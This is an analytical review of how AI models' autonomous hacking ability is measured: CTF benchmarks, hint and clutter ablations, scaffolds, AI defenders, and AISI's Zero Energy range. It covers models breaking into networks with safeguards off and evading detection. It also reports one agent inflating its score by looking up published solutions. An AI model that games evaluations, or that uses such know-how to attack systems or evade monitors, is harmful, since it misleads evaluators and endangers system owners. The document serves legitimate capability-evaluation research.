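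It is less clear that scenarios revealed progress that the single tasks missed. On vulnerabilities and exploits, Sol's failure rate was 15% and Astra's was zero, while on scenarios the rate fell from 73% to 41%. Astra therefore eliminated a larger share of the failures on the single tasks, though with a perfect score there, those tasks could not measure any further improvement.

Chain length alone could explain much of Sol's low scenario score. At 85% per step, a chain of eight independent steps would succeed 27% of the time, even with no weakness in planning. Chain length doesn't explain Astra's failures. If scenarios consisted only of steps like the single tasks on which it never failed, Astra should have completed all of them, but it failed in 41% of attempts.

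The scenarios must therefore have required something more. They may have had harder steps, or Astra may have lost track of long plans. Astra may also have failed to avoid detection, since it succeeded at this only about half the time in single tasks and CyScenarioBench includes monitoring tools. But Astra was hardly better than Sol at avoiding detection, so this skill can't explain why Astra scored so much higher than Sol on the scenarios. Irregular could separate these possibilities by publishing the step where each failed run stopped.

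In its earlier report, Irregular concluded that Sol was still unreliable at carrying out many kinds of operation from start to finish. It found that Sol did worse on tasks that required long, coherent reasoning or quick decisions. Sol and its predecessor, GPT-5.5, scored within two percentage points of each other in every area of the single tasks, but Sol solved one scenario that GPT-5.5 had not.

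### What outsiders cannot check

Irregular keeps its scenarios private so that models can't learn the solutions in training. This is a good reason, because agents in the CTFusion project did much worse on live competitions than on published challenges. But the secrecy means outsiders can't judge whether the monitoring tools behave like real ones, whether the scenarios have unplanned routes to the goal, or whether the scoring is correct. Irregular also withholds the technical details of new flaws that models find in real products, because attackers could exploit the flaws before the makers fix them.

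OpenAI gives a similar reason for sharing the details of its biological threat scenarios only with selected third parties. The argument is weaker for a simulated network with planted, well-known weaknesses, because describing it would tell an attacker little. OpenAI's account of Online Retailer shows how much a developer can reveal about a range without giving a usable procedure.

Changes to the tests make it hard to follow progress over time. CyScenarioBench had 11 scenarios in one report and 10 in the next, and Irregular doesn't explain the difference. Retesting an older model on the new set, as OpenAI did in 2025 and Irregular did with Sol, solves most of this problem for the two models being compared, but it doesn't make the new scores comparable to those of models that nobody retested.

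Irregular also depends on AI companies for early access to the models it tests. It says it worked with OpenAI on both reports and praises the company's commitment to testing, but it doesn't say whether OpenAI paid for the work or could approve the text. Any bias could raise or lower the scores, since a developer might welcome a low score that justifies fewer restrictions or a high one that advertises the model to security companies.

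Tests by a government body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), are a partial check on Irregular's results. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports tests of three OpenAI models on the institute's own Zero Energy range, with the models' cyber safeguards switched off. Such tests can confirm that the models are capable attackers, but they can't verify a score on Irregular's private scenarios. To allow that, Irregular would have to let an outside reviewer inspect the scenarios. It could also publish the number of attempts and the SOLVE+ step scores for each scenario without giving away a solution.

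## Experiments that change one feature of the environment

The comparisons so far are of whole formats. A few researchers have instead tried to change one feature at a time while keeping the model and its budget fixed, though some of their experiments change more than one thing.

### Telling the agent where to look

In *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, Liu, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University (2026) varied how much the agent knows at the start. They built eight networks with 156 internal hosts, of which 43 belong to the planned attack chains and 113 are decoys or supporting services. Each network has three to seven segments connected only through certain hosts, so an agent has to take over one of those hosts before it can see the next segment. Some networks also have honeypots (false targets that reveal an attacker), antivirus software or an AI agent that reacts to suspicious activity. A separate set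 of tests covers 110 flaws in 15 real web applications, such as WordPress.

Agents scored on a network by leaving a marker file on each host they took over, and on a web application by submitting an attack that worked. They had up to 500 steps per network and 150 per application, with a time limit of two hours.

At Level 0, the agent receives only a starting address. At Level 1, it also learns which pages are vulnerable in a web application, or how the segments and hosts connect in a network. At Level 2, it learns the type of each flaw in a web application, or details of the specific weaknesses in a network, such as the catalogue number of a known software flaw or the location of a leaked password. The table shows the results for GPT-5.5 running in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

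| Level | Web flaws, average of three attempts | Web flaws, at least one of three | Network targets, average of three attempts | Network targets, at least one of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.1% | 28.2% | 31.7% | 43.9% |
| 1 | 32.1% | 47.3% | 32.5% | 43.9% |
| 2 | 33.0% | 43.6% | 46.3% | 68.3% |

On the web applications, nearly all of the gain came from knowing where the flaws were. The success rate doubled at Level 1 and rose by less than one point at Level 2. The other five models also gained 6 to 9 points from the locations, while the type of flaw helped only some of them. Without hints, GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws two interactions away from the start page but only 11% of those six away, which fits this explanation. The deeper flaws may also have been harder to exploit, but that would not explain why the locations helped so much.

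Inside the networks, a map made almost no difference for five of the six models, changing their averages by less than two points, while the average for Claude Opus 4.7 fell by more than four. A map shows which hosts exist but not which of them matter. Level 2 supplies that information, and all six models did 3 to 15 points better with it than with no hints. The logs show that agents wasted many steps on hosts with no exploitable weakness, which fits the earlier calculation of search effort.

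Level 2 shortens the search, but it also tells the agent the exact flaw and therefore which attack to prepare. The 15-point gain for GPT-5.5 thus combines the benefit of knowing where to look with the benefit of knowing what the flaw is. To separate the two, testers could name the vulnerable hosts without describing their flaws. They could also remove the 113 decoys and give no hints, which would directly measure how much the decoys affect performance.

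### What still went wrong with hints

Even at Level 2, GPT-5.5 missed more than half of the network targets in an average attempt. The published percentages fit a total of 41 targets, which would mean it reached an average of 19 per attempt and 28 in at least one of the three attempts. It could reach some targets but not reliably, which explains the difference of nine. It never reached the other 13, perhaps because it lacked a skill they required or because it failed at an earlier host that blocked the way to them. It may also have run out of time, since the average run took 75 of the 120 minutes.

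The web results have a similar problem. One of the applications has 16 known flaws, and the agent had 150 steps for all of them, or about nine per flaw. An agent that knew every location could still have run out of steps. The experiment therefore shows that searching takes many steps, but not how many of the remaining flaws were beyond GPT-5.5's ability.

Liu and colleagues also describe a case that none of the agents solved without hints. The agents took over an internal wiki but didn't search it thoroughly for passwords. One of the passwords there would have given them access to the company's code store, and from there a way to reach another host. Ghanem found that generated ranges lack this kind of clue. PentestGPT-V2, an agent designed for penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses), failed in the same way with the same budget.

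Results also varied widely from run to run. Over three attempts without hints, GPT-5.5 found 31 different web flaws, 17 of them at least twice. Its average success rate implies 53 finds in total, so it found five flaws in all three attempts, 12 in two and 14 in one. At a 16% success rate, three attempts would have found about 45 different flaws if every flaw had been equally easy to find, and 18 if every attempt had found the same ones. The actual figure of 31 suggests that some flaws were consistently easier to find, but that luck mattered too. In one network, GPT-5.5 failed with a ready-made attack tool in one attempt, then wrote its own and succeeded in another. With this much variation, an experiment with one run per condition could easily miss a real effect or show a false one.

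There is much less evidence on defences. Agents repeatedly set off honeypots and triggered warnings in the logs. In the cases the paper describes, antivirus software was less of an obstacle. When it deleted an agent's backdoor, the agent altered the file and got back in. The paper gives no counts for either and doesn't compare the same network with and without these defences, so we can't tell how much they lowered the scores. If nobody responds to the alarm, a honeypot only wastes the steps an agent spends on it.

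### Taking hints away from puzzles

The same experiment can be run in reverse by removing hints, which many CTF challenges include. Auto-Pen-Bench, a set of 33 CTF challenges, often tells the agent which service to attack and sometimes outlines the attack. Mai and colleagues cut these instructions down to the goal and the range of network addresses containing the target. They kept the challenges, models and agents the same, and counted a challenge as solved if any of five attempts succeeded.

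| Agent and model | Solved with the usual hints | Solved without them |
|---|---|---|
| TermiAgent, DeepSeek-V3 | 15 | 8 |
| TermiAgent, Qwen3-30B | 15 | 10 |
| VulnBot, DeepSeek-V3 | 9 | 3 |
| VulnBot, Qwen3-30B | 7 | 2 |

Without the hints, the number of solved challenges across the four combinations fell from 46 to 23, although the targets were no more realistic. VulnBot lost about two-thirds of its successes, and TermiAgent lost two-fifths. Some of the difference between puzzles and ranges may therefore come from the task description, which testers could easily change.

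### Clutter inside one program

Researchers can also alter a challenge's code without changing how to solve it. Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) did this in *Capture the Flags* with 16 Python challenges, two from Cybench and 14 from InterCode. They made 23 versions of each by renaming things, inserting useless code or scrambling the program. Every version behaves exactly like the original, so the same attack works, and the researchers' software confirms this by running a known solution.

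The experiment covered nine models, four of which were also tested in a setting with more reasoning, for a total of 13 configurations. Each configuration had five attempts at every version, of up to 200,000 tokens each.

| Change to the program | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 98.0% |
| New names for all variables, functions and classes | 97.3% |
| Irrelevant comments | 97.0% |
| Useless conditions | 95.1% |
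| Unused functions | 94.3% |
| Loops that never run | 88.5% |
| Comments, conditions, functions and loops together | 64.0% |
| The same mixture, after renaming | 55.7% |
| Automatic scrambling and compression | 28.4% |

Each kind of clutter lowered the success rate only slightly on its own, but mixing them lowered it to 64%. If the four separate effects had multiplied, the rate would have been about 82%. The mixed versions weren't much longer, because the researchers inserted less of each kind, so the variety of the clutter seems to have mattered as well as the amount.

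The models ran out of tokens in 97.9% of the failed attempts and rarely gave a wrong answer. They ran almost twice as many commands on the mixed versions as on the originals, mostly to search for the relevant lines, so they reached the token limit more often. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens even in its low-budget runs, over 12 times the limit here, so the drop might be much smaller in AISI's setup. Honarvar and colleagues did not test larger budgets because of the cost.

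Scrambling is probably a more serious obstacle than the 28.4% success rate suggests. Three of the 16 challenges only require the agent to run the program, and the models solved these in nearly every version. Those three account for almost 19 of the 28 percentage points, and the success rate on the other 13 challenges was about 12%.

Renaming had little effect, which is some evidence that the models weren't relying on familiar names from published solutions. But the task descriptions stayed the same, so a model could still have recognised a challenge. The researchers chose challenges that leading models could already solve well within the token limit, so the results don't show how clutter affects performance on hard ones. An agent that has the whole program in front of it can also search it for keywords with one command, whereas in a network it first has to reach the machine where the clue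 is.

### Harmless services on the same host

TermiBench, the collection from Mai and colleagues, is closer to this situation. In it, one vulnerable service shares a host with up to seven harmless ones. The harmless services come from the 14 most common applications in a scan of the internet. Agents receive only a range of addresses, and they succeed if they gain the ability to run commands on the host in at least one of five attempts.

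TermiAgent did better on busier hosts with one of the four models, and the combined results for all four show no harm from noise either. Its overall success rate was 43% on hosts with no harmless services, 49% with one, 45% with three, 51% with five and 54% with seven. Harmless services are unlikely to help an attacker, and the busier hosts may have had easier vulnerabilities. Testing each vulnerability at every noise level would rule out that explanation.

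These results seem to conflict with those of Jiang and colleagues, whose agents lost about ten points when the number of visible hosts rose from 7 to 50. The difference may be because TermiAgent faced only seven extra services rather than 43 extra hosts, and its selective memory may also have limited the harm. On hosts that VulnBot could also break into, TermiAgent's successful attempts took only about 12 minutes, whereas the agents in the larger networks were often close to their one-hour limit. Extra hosts and services probably do the most harm when an agent has little time to spare.

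### Changing the scaffold and leaving the network alone

Changing only the scaffold can also make a large difference. In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 with two scaffolds on MHBench, their set of 40 networks with 22 to 50 hosts each. The model reached at least one important file or host in 3 of the 40 networks when it had a plain command line and instructions written with an expert's help, and in 37 when it had the Incalmo scaffold.

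With Incalmo, the model chooses from a few broad tasks, such as scanning a network or moving to another host, instead of writing the commands itself. Conventional programs carry out these tasks using a library of known attacks. Other programs record what the attacker has learned and work out possible routes, so the model can look these up instead of keeping everything in its own record.

The failures with the plain command line show why this helped. In a closer study of three models on some of the networks, 47 to 90% of the tasks the models attempted were irrelevant to the goal, and they carried out 6 to 41% of the tasks incorrectly. In one run, the record reached 54,000 tokens after 108 commands, and a single command returned a list of file names 30,000 characters long.

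Incalmo removes several of these problems at once, so the jump from 3 to 37 doesn't show which of them mattered most. When Singer and colleagues replaced the conventional programs with language models, the models carried out the tasks poorly, which suggests that much of the gain came from the programs' skill at those tasks. Even Claude Haiku 3.5, a smaller and older model, succeeded in most networks with Incalmo. The same team built both the scaffold and the networks, so the library may suit these networks better than others.

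Testing a model with Incalmo measures what an attacker could do with the model and good tools, while testing it with a plain command line comes closer to measuring the model's own ability. Both scores are useful, but a tester who used one scaffold for puzzles and another for ranges could easily mistake the effect of the scaffold for an effect of realism.

Scaffolds also affect results on puzzles. On the 33 Auto-Pen-Bench challenges with their usual hints, Mai and colleagues found that GPT-5 solved 3 with VulnBot, 11 with TermiAgent and 22 with the collection's built-in agent. VulnBot often couldn't run the complicated commands that GPT-5 wrote. The researchers suspect that GPT-5 had seen published solutions that used the built-in agent, which would inflate its score of 22.

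New challenges avoid that problem. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) tested four scaffolds with three Claude models on 17 challenges written for a live university contest. The choice of scaffold made a large difference for the stronger models, which did best with scaffolds that combined long-term planning with good interactive tools. All four scaffolds did about equally badly with weaker models. This differs from the result for Haiku with Incalmo, probably because Incalmo's programs carry out the attack themselves, while an ordinary scaffold only gives the model better tools.

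Using more agents doesn't necessarily capture more flags. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 against Dante, a commercial training network with 15 machines and 27 flags. It captured 14 flags both as a single agent and when it could create helpers that worked separately. When the helpers could communicate, it appeared to capture 19, but it had found published solutions online, and the researchers could verify only 14.

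The same team also ran Opus 4.6 with ordinary hacking tools on eight MHBench networks. The model captured 67 of 164 flags, including every flag in the four smaller networks. Newer models may therefore depend less on a scaffold like Incalmo. But the two teams used different networks, time limits and scoring, so confirming this would require testing a current model with both scaffolds.

### Adding a defender

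Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also tested the effect of an active defender, which range builders have mostly left out. They had Opus 4.6 attack two MHBench networks for an hour each, with and without AI defenders. The defenders could change firewall rules, stop suspicious programs, replace passwords and isolate hosts. The table shows how many flags the attacker captured.

| Defence | Network with 6 hosts | Network with 30 hosts |
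|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One defender on a single host | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| A defender on every host | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One defender in control of all hosts | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

A defender on a single host achieved little because the attacker could use another host with the same weakness. One such defender also locked itself out of its own machine.

On the larger network, the complete defences worked by making every server unreachable. This kept the attacker from stealing data, but it would also have kept employees and customers from using the servers. The experiment had no ordinary users and no penalty for an outage, so a defence that shut the company down still counted as a success. Testers could prevent this by simulating normal work during the attack and counting a defence as successful only if that work continued.

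It's also unclear whether the defence had to be active. On the smaller network, the defender in control of all hosts locked them down within about three minutes, while the attacker needed 29 minutes to capture its first flag when unopposed. A script that applied the same settings before the attack might have worked equally well. Running such a script as a third condition would separate the effect of hardening from the effect of detecting and responding to an intruder.

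The team tried two larger scenarios from CYBER RANGES, a company that sells training exercises to governments and armies. In both, the defender had a 30-minute head start, full documentation and administrator passwords. In a military intelligence scenario, the attacker compromised 16 hosts without a defender and none with one. In a company network, the attacker compromised 45% fewer hosts when there was a defender and needed about three times as long. A smaller defending model, alias2-mini, detected the attacker ten times faster in the company network but failed to replace stolen passwords and locked itself out. The attacker compromised 11 of 13 hosts, the same number as with no defender, so detection alone is a poor measure of defence.

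The authors work mainly for CYBER RANGES and for Alias Robotics, a security company, and both companies stand to gain if customers want AI defenders. The paper gives two conflicting baselines for the undefended 30-host network, 100% in the introduction and 20 of 30 flags in the results. It also reports only one flag count for each setup, although runs like these vary a lot. The drop from 20 flags to none is too large to be chance, but the differences between 18, 20 and 21 are probably random variation.

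### People, agents and what earlier attackers leave behind

RAND kept its CTF challenges the same and changed who attempted them. In its earlier trials, people worked for up to eight hours, some of them with chatbots from August 2025. The chatbots gave no statistically significant advantage, and almost nobody solved the harder challenges, even among participants with some security background. In 2026, the researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with simple instructions and a little human help when a program hung.

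The challenges stayed the same, but the model, the scaffold and the human role all changed, so the improvement can't be credited to any one of them. The contest that Tang and colleagues studied suggests that the human role mattered. Its participants also had an AI assistant, and poor instructions and missing context often held them back more than the model's reasoning did. The best autonomous agent scored 4,900 of 7,700 points on the same challenges, which would have put it second among the human teams. A tester could check the effect of the human role by giving people and an autonomous scaffold the same model.

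The model that saved time by building on another's progress was using an unusual feature of the environment, the traces of earlier attacks. RAND warns that agents may be able to do the same in real systems if defenders have only partly patched them or haven't fully dealt with an earlier incident. The CYBER RANGES scenarios contain such traces by design, but the researchers didn't test a version without them, so nobody knows how much the traces helped. To find out, testers could run the same agent on a freshly reset network and on one where an earlier attack had stopped halfway.

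### Version drift, and the experiment that would test it

None of these experiments changes software versions alone. The closest evidence is about the attacker's own tools. Mai and colleagues had a language model package public attack programs for 30 known flaws so that an agent could run them. About 63% of the packaged programs worked when the descriptions were complete, 43% when the descriptions left out the version of the programming language, and none when they left out the required code libraries. Small mismatches can break an attack, but a real target's version may also differ from what the agent expects, and the agent then has to notice the mismatch and adapt.

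Testers could study version drift using 30 services for which they already have a working attack. They would run each service in four versions and keep the network, model, scaffold and token budget the same.

| What the documentation tells the agent | What is actually running | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| The version the known attack was written for | The same version | The baseline |
| The same version | A slightly different one, still vulnerable | Whether the agent can adapt the attack |
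| A vulnerable version | An updated one without the flaw | Whether it recognises a dead end |
| An updated version | An old one that still has the flaw | Whether it checks what it has read |

Each network would need a second route to the goal so that the task could still be solved after an update removed the flaw. Testers would also have to adapt their own attack to each vulnerable version, because a small change could make the flaw unusable and the test of adaptation impossible to pass.

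Drift could raise or lower a score. An unexpected update can remove a way in, while a forgotten old version of a program can add one that defenders relying on the documentation would have no reason to look for. Even large effects might cancel out in an average over all four versions of the environment, so testers should report the score for each version separately.

An 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 60% to 45% would require about 170 attempts per version, or roughly six for each of the 30 services. At AISI's average cost of about $10 for an attempt with up to 50 million tokens, comparing two versions would cost around $3,500. Repeating the comparison with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt would show whether drift stops an agent altogether or only makes the attack take longer.

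## Tests in which nobody planted a route

The proposed version-drift experiment would require testers to have a working attack for every service. In some tests from 2026, the testers had no known way in. They built or chose a target, gave the model an objective and let it find out whether one existed. Like a real intruder, the model couldn't assume that the target had a weakness, whereas an agent working on a CTF challenge can assume that a solution exists.

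### What success and failure mean without a known solution

A model that succeeds has discovered something, because nobody had written a solution for it to remember. A flaw in a common product matters to everyone who uses it, but the discovery may be of limited interest if it is a mistake the testers made when setting up their own network, since that mistake may exist nowhere else.

Failure is harder to interpret, because the task may be impossible. Suppose the testers think there is a probability $q$ that a solution exists, and that a model would find an existing solution with probability $p$ in each attempt. After $n$ independent failures, the probability that a solution exists is

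$$\frac{q(1-p)^n}{q(1-p)^n + 1 - q}.$$

If $q$ is 50% and a strong model with $p = 0.3$ fails ten times, the probability that the task is possible falls to about 3%. If a weak model with $p = 0.05$ fails ten times, it falls only to 37%. The testers don't know $p$ in advance, so they can't tell a weak model from an impossible task by counting failures. But a single success by any model shows that the task is possible, and other models' failures on it are then evidence about those models.

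Partial progress is also harder to measure because there is no planned chain of steps to count. An agent that came close to succeeding scores zero, as does one that never got started. Testers can instead define stages by what the agent controls, such as its first account or its first server, because these don't depend on the route it took.

### How AISI built Zero Energy

The AI Security Institute (AISI) published its results for the Zero Energy range on 1 December 2026. The range imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI describes the network as "threat-modelled", meaning that the designers worked out in advance how someone might attack it.

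The network runs on Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions on Windows machines. It has three forests (self-contained sets of accounts and machines), one each for corporate work, management and research. An administrator of one forest has no automatic power in another. The network also has the security controls described earlier, including endpoint protection and a dedicated workstation for administrators.

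Each model started on a machine running Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with security-testing tools. The model had network access but no login credentials for the company's systems. Its goal was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research forest by recovering the hash, or scrambled form, of the administrator's password. Help Net Security reports that the models received only this objective.

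Testers can check the hash against the real one, as they would a flag, so a test without a planted route can still have an objective that is easy to grade. But a correct hash doesn't show whether the agent could have stolen research data afterwards or kept its access for a week.

### Which models solved it

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
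| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Engadget reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. A typical run took about three times as long, although several headlines gave five hours as the model's time. The median run used 73.1 million tokens.

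Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, so it must have run several attempts at once. At the median price per attempt, all twelve attempts would have cost roughly $2,000, which is little for a range that took five months to build.

According to AISI's technical report, as quoted by Help Net Security, the models "formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them" and built or repaired their own tools. They drew on protocol analysis, cryptography and operating system internals. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges, which had planted routes that a model could follow without inventing anything. The models may have behaved differently in Zero Energy partly because the range required it.

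The two Astra models' results show that the range can be solved, so GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are evidence about its ability. The results don't show how far behind Sol is, because a moderate improvement at each step of a long chain can look like a jump from never finishing to nearly always finishing.

If all 23 successful runs used the same weakness, the success rate might fall to zero once AISI closed it, but if they used several, closing one would make little difference. The models' consistency is compatible with either possibility.

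Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* describes the two Astra models as far more capable than Claude Mythos Preview at finding attack paths. These results can't show whether this is true, because AISI tested only OpenAI models on Zero Energy. AISI plans to test models from other companies.

### How the test conditions affected its difficulty

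AISI devotes much of its report to the test's limitations. Some made the range easier than a well-run company network, some made it harder, and the effect of others is unclear.

| Condition | Likely effect on the attacker's success | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Router error | Higher | The models could skip the outward-facing hosts |
| Some Windows protections switched off | Higher | These protections make it harder to steal login secrets |
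| Updates from before September 2026 only | Higher | Flaws fixed since then remained open |
| No security team | Higher | Nobody could investigate an alarm or cut off the attacker |
| Developer's cyber safeguards switched off | Higher | The public versions refuse some requests |
| No internet access | Lower | The models couldn't download tools or look anything up |
| No human help | Lower | An expert could have steered a model out of a dead end |
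| No cloud services | Unclear | Cloud systems have different weaknesses and defences |
| No real users | Unclear | There was nobody to deceive and nobody to notice |
| No legacy systems or clutter | Unclear | There was less to search, but there were also fewer forgotten ways in |

The router error mentioned earlier is the most important of these. It let the models reach even the domain controllers, the servers that check logins, directly from their starting machine. Diario TI reports that AISI's own review missed the error.

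The successes therefore don't show that either model can get past the outer hosts. If GPT-6.2 Astra could do that only 30% of the time, it would have solved a corrected range in about four of its twelve runs, not all twelve.

The error matters less for what happened afterwards. Mathur quotes AISI as saying that the models began from a position of "assumed compromise". Companies often order security tests on that basis, since an employee will eventually open a malicious attachment. The models also started without a password or account, so they had less help than an intruder who starts from an employee's PC. AISI's next version will have stronger network isolation and two separate starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. The difference between the two scores will show how much harder the outer defences make an attack.

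The protections that AISI switched off include Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects login secrets. The goal was itself a login secret, so this defence may have been directly relevant, depending on the route. Repeating the test with only Credential Guard turned back on would show how much it matters.

When AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra, the oldest missing updates were at least ten weeks old. A company that follows official advice would have installed many of them. The models had no internet access, so they couldn't look up which flaws the updates fixed, but they might have rediscovered one.

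AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling". That is fair for this range, since better scaffolds, larger budgets or human help could only improve the models' results. It would be misleading as a prediction for company networks, where a security team, the updates missing from the range and a correctly configured router would all make an attack harder.

### A hardened but tidy network

Zero Energy tests an agent's ability to get through defences much better than it tests the agent's ability to find its way through a messy environment.

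In the invented payroll network, the attacker got in because an administrator had reused a password and nobody had disconnected an old test server. Hardening would remove both weaknesses. The backup account would have its own password, and administrators would log in only from their dedicated workstation, so their passwords would never reach an ordinary PC. An agent that found the old settings file would have nowhere to use the password. To go further, it would have to find a flaw in how the machines check each other's identity or in the software itself.

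Tidying the network would remove most of the nine thousand documents and the dozens of irrelevant accounts, so the agent could examine everything that was left. In a small, tidy network, an agent can use most of its tokens to study a few well-defended services, which suits the kind of research AISI observed. In a large company, it would first have to work out which of several thousand machines were worth studying.

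A messy network would also contain more mistakes, so the models might never have needed original research. Adding clutter to Zero Energy could therefore lower or raise the score. Jiang and colleagues kept the attack chain fixed, so the ten-point loss they measured mostly reflects the added difficulty of searching. AISI could measure both effects by adding harmless services and documents, which can only slow the agent down, in one test, and realistic old systems with their usual weaknesses in another.

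Press accounts have sometimes confused the two properties. Mathur calls Zero Energy a small, weakly defended network with stronger security controls, which is contradictory. AISI uses "small, weakly defended" only for The Last Ones.

### What it implies about real companies

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on computer security, responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). In it, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against taking the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He added that the test provides no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

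Haigh also said that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Help Net Security reports that he thinks it is possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees.

The two positions are compatible, since one is about every hardened network and the other is about some ordinary ones. But the test alone doesn't establish the claim about ordinary networks. A network can be weaker than Zero Energy and still be harder for a model if it is large and confusing or if people are monitoring it. Haigh's judgement also rests on the NCSC's knowledge of real companies, and outsiders can't check how common each weakness is. Testers can't estimate the share of companies at risk from a single range, however realistic. They would need to know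 how models do on a representative sample of networks.

There is some evidence that models can break into weakly defended real systems. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026. In most cases they used basic means that required no original research, such as reusing exposed credentials. Hardened ranges remove this kind of weakness. We can't calculate a success rate from these incidents, because nobody has counted the real systems that models tried and failed to enter.

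If models could easily break into ordinary companies, one might expect many more attacks. Martin wrote in September that nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks comparable to the record rate at which software makers were issuing updates. However, attackers may lack access to versions of the strongest models without safeguards. In December, The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) listed recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department. These cases are weak evidence of what models can do autonomously, because "AI-assisted" can describe a model that wrote one email or one that ran the whole attack.

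That last obstacle may soon disappear. Haigh expects open-weight models to match the Astra models' hacking ability during 2027, based on AISI's estimates of how far they lag. GPT-6 Astra was released in September 2026, so even with the lag of about seven months that AISI measured for GLM-5.2 on The Last Ones, a comparable open-weight model would appear around April 2027.

Detection could still protect many companies. Diario TI reports that Haigh thinks such attacks would be noticeable, but that this helps only if defenders react in time. On Zero Energy, defenders would usually have had more than half a day, and at least five hours in the fastest run. AISI didn't measure detection, so nobody knows how much of that time would remain after the first clear alarm.

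### Real products instead of a built network

Irregular's FrontierCyber collection avoids one weakness of Zero Energy, whose builders can accidentally create the way in. Its 226 challenges use current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. The model receives a security objective that Irregular can verify, and nobody has planted a flaw or planned a route. Some challenges require the model to discover a new vulnerability, while others can be solved by exploiting a known one in a realistic configuration.

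Irregular groups the challenges by how hard it expects them to be. The table gives the success rates of two OpenAI models on the same version of the collection.

| Expected difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| Challenges solved | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |

Irregular's predictions of difficulty don't match the results well. Sol did about equally well on Easy, Medium and Hard challenges, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. The exception is the Elite category, where neither model solved any challenges. It is hard to predict how difficult a flaw will be to find when nobody knows what or where it is.

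That zero comes from few challenges. If the percentages are shares of challenges solved, Sol's 34 solves mean that at least 195 challenges are Easy, Medium or Hard, which leaves at most about 30 Elite ones. A model that could solve one in twelve similar challenges would still fail all 30 about 7% of the time.

Astra solved 86 challenges, 38% of the collection, but the maximum possible score is unknown because some targets may have no flaw that anyone could use to reach the objective. If only half of the challenges were solvable, Astra solved 76% of those. The two models can still be compared, since both faced the same targets. Astra solved about two and a half times as many challenges as Sol, a larger proportional gain than on Irregular's private attack scenarios, where the success rate roughly doubled.

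Irregular describes three of Astra's discoveries in general terms. The first is a flaw in a widely used open-source database system that let the model run its own code on the server. The flaw was still present in the newest version. The second is in a common browser's JavaScript engine, the part that runs web pages' code. The third let a phone app with permission only to read text messages change or delete them. Irregular is reporting the flaws to those responsible for the products.

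In the browser test, Irregular had switched off the sandbox, a restricted area that limits the damage a web page's code can do. An attacker who used the flaw against an ordinary browser would need a second flaw to escape the sandbox. Irregular tested the engine alone, so it learned that the model could break one layer of protection, but not whether it could break both in sequence.

Irregular also says that Astra did not succeed against any fully hardened target, whereas in AISI's test the same model solved a hardened range every time. The two organisations probably mean different things by "hardened". Zero Energy is a careful arrangement of ordinary products, with some protections missing and many services that have to trust one another, and an attacker can look for a mistake in any of those connections. A fully hardened single product may offer only a few points of attack, all of which its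 makers have examined closely. A reader therefore learns little from the word "hardened" without a list of the controls that were switched on.

### AISI's attack on its own cloud platform

AISI has also tested models on a system built for real work. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise on AISI's internal research platform, which runs on Amazon's cloud service. The target was a staging copy, where engineers try out changes. It had the same configuration and monitoring as the working version but no real data. One result was the five-step attack that a model found for under £150.

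The team assumed the attacker had an ordinary researcher's access to a developer's virtual machine. From there, the models tried to gain extra permissions, reach other researchers' data or steal credentials. The team used three methods: a coding agent reviewed the platform's source code, an autonomous agent probed the running system, and a security researcher directed a model and approved each action before it ran.

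The code review was the easiest to set up and produced the most reports of "high" or "critical" flaws, but many were wrong or exaggerated. Some described deliberate design choices, and others described problems that a safeguard elsewhere in the code already prevented. Only experienced engineers could tell which reports were accurate, so this method took the most human time.

Suppose a model reports 40 serious flaws, of which four are real, and an engineer needs two hours to check each report. The team then spends 20 hours of expert time per real flaw, which costs far more than the model's tokens. A CTF challenge doesn't expose this problem, because the grader rejects a wrong flag immediately and without penalty.

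The other two methods both found the five-step attack. An agent that reaches forbidden data has demonstrated the weakness, which leaves much less to dispute. The code reviewer could also read the private source code, an advantage that outside attackers usually lack.

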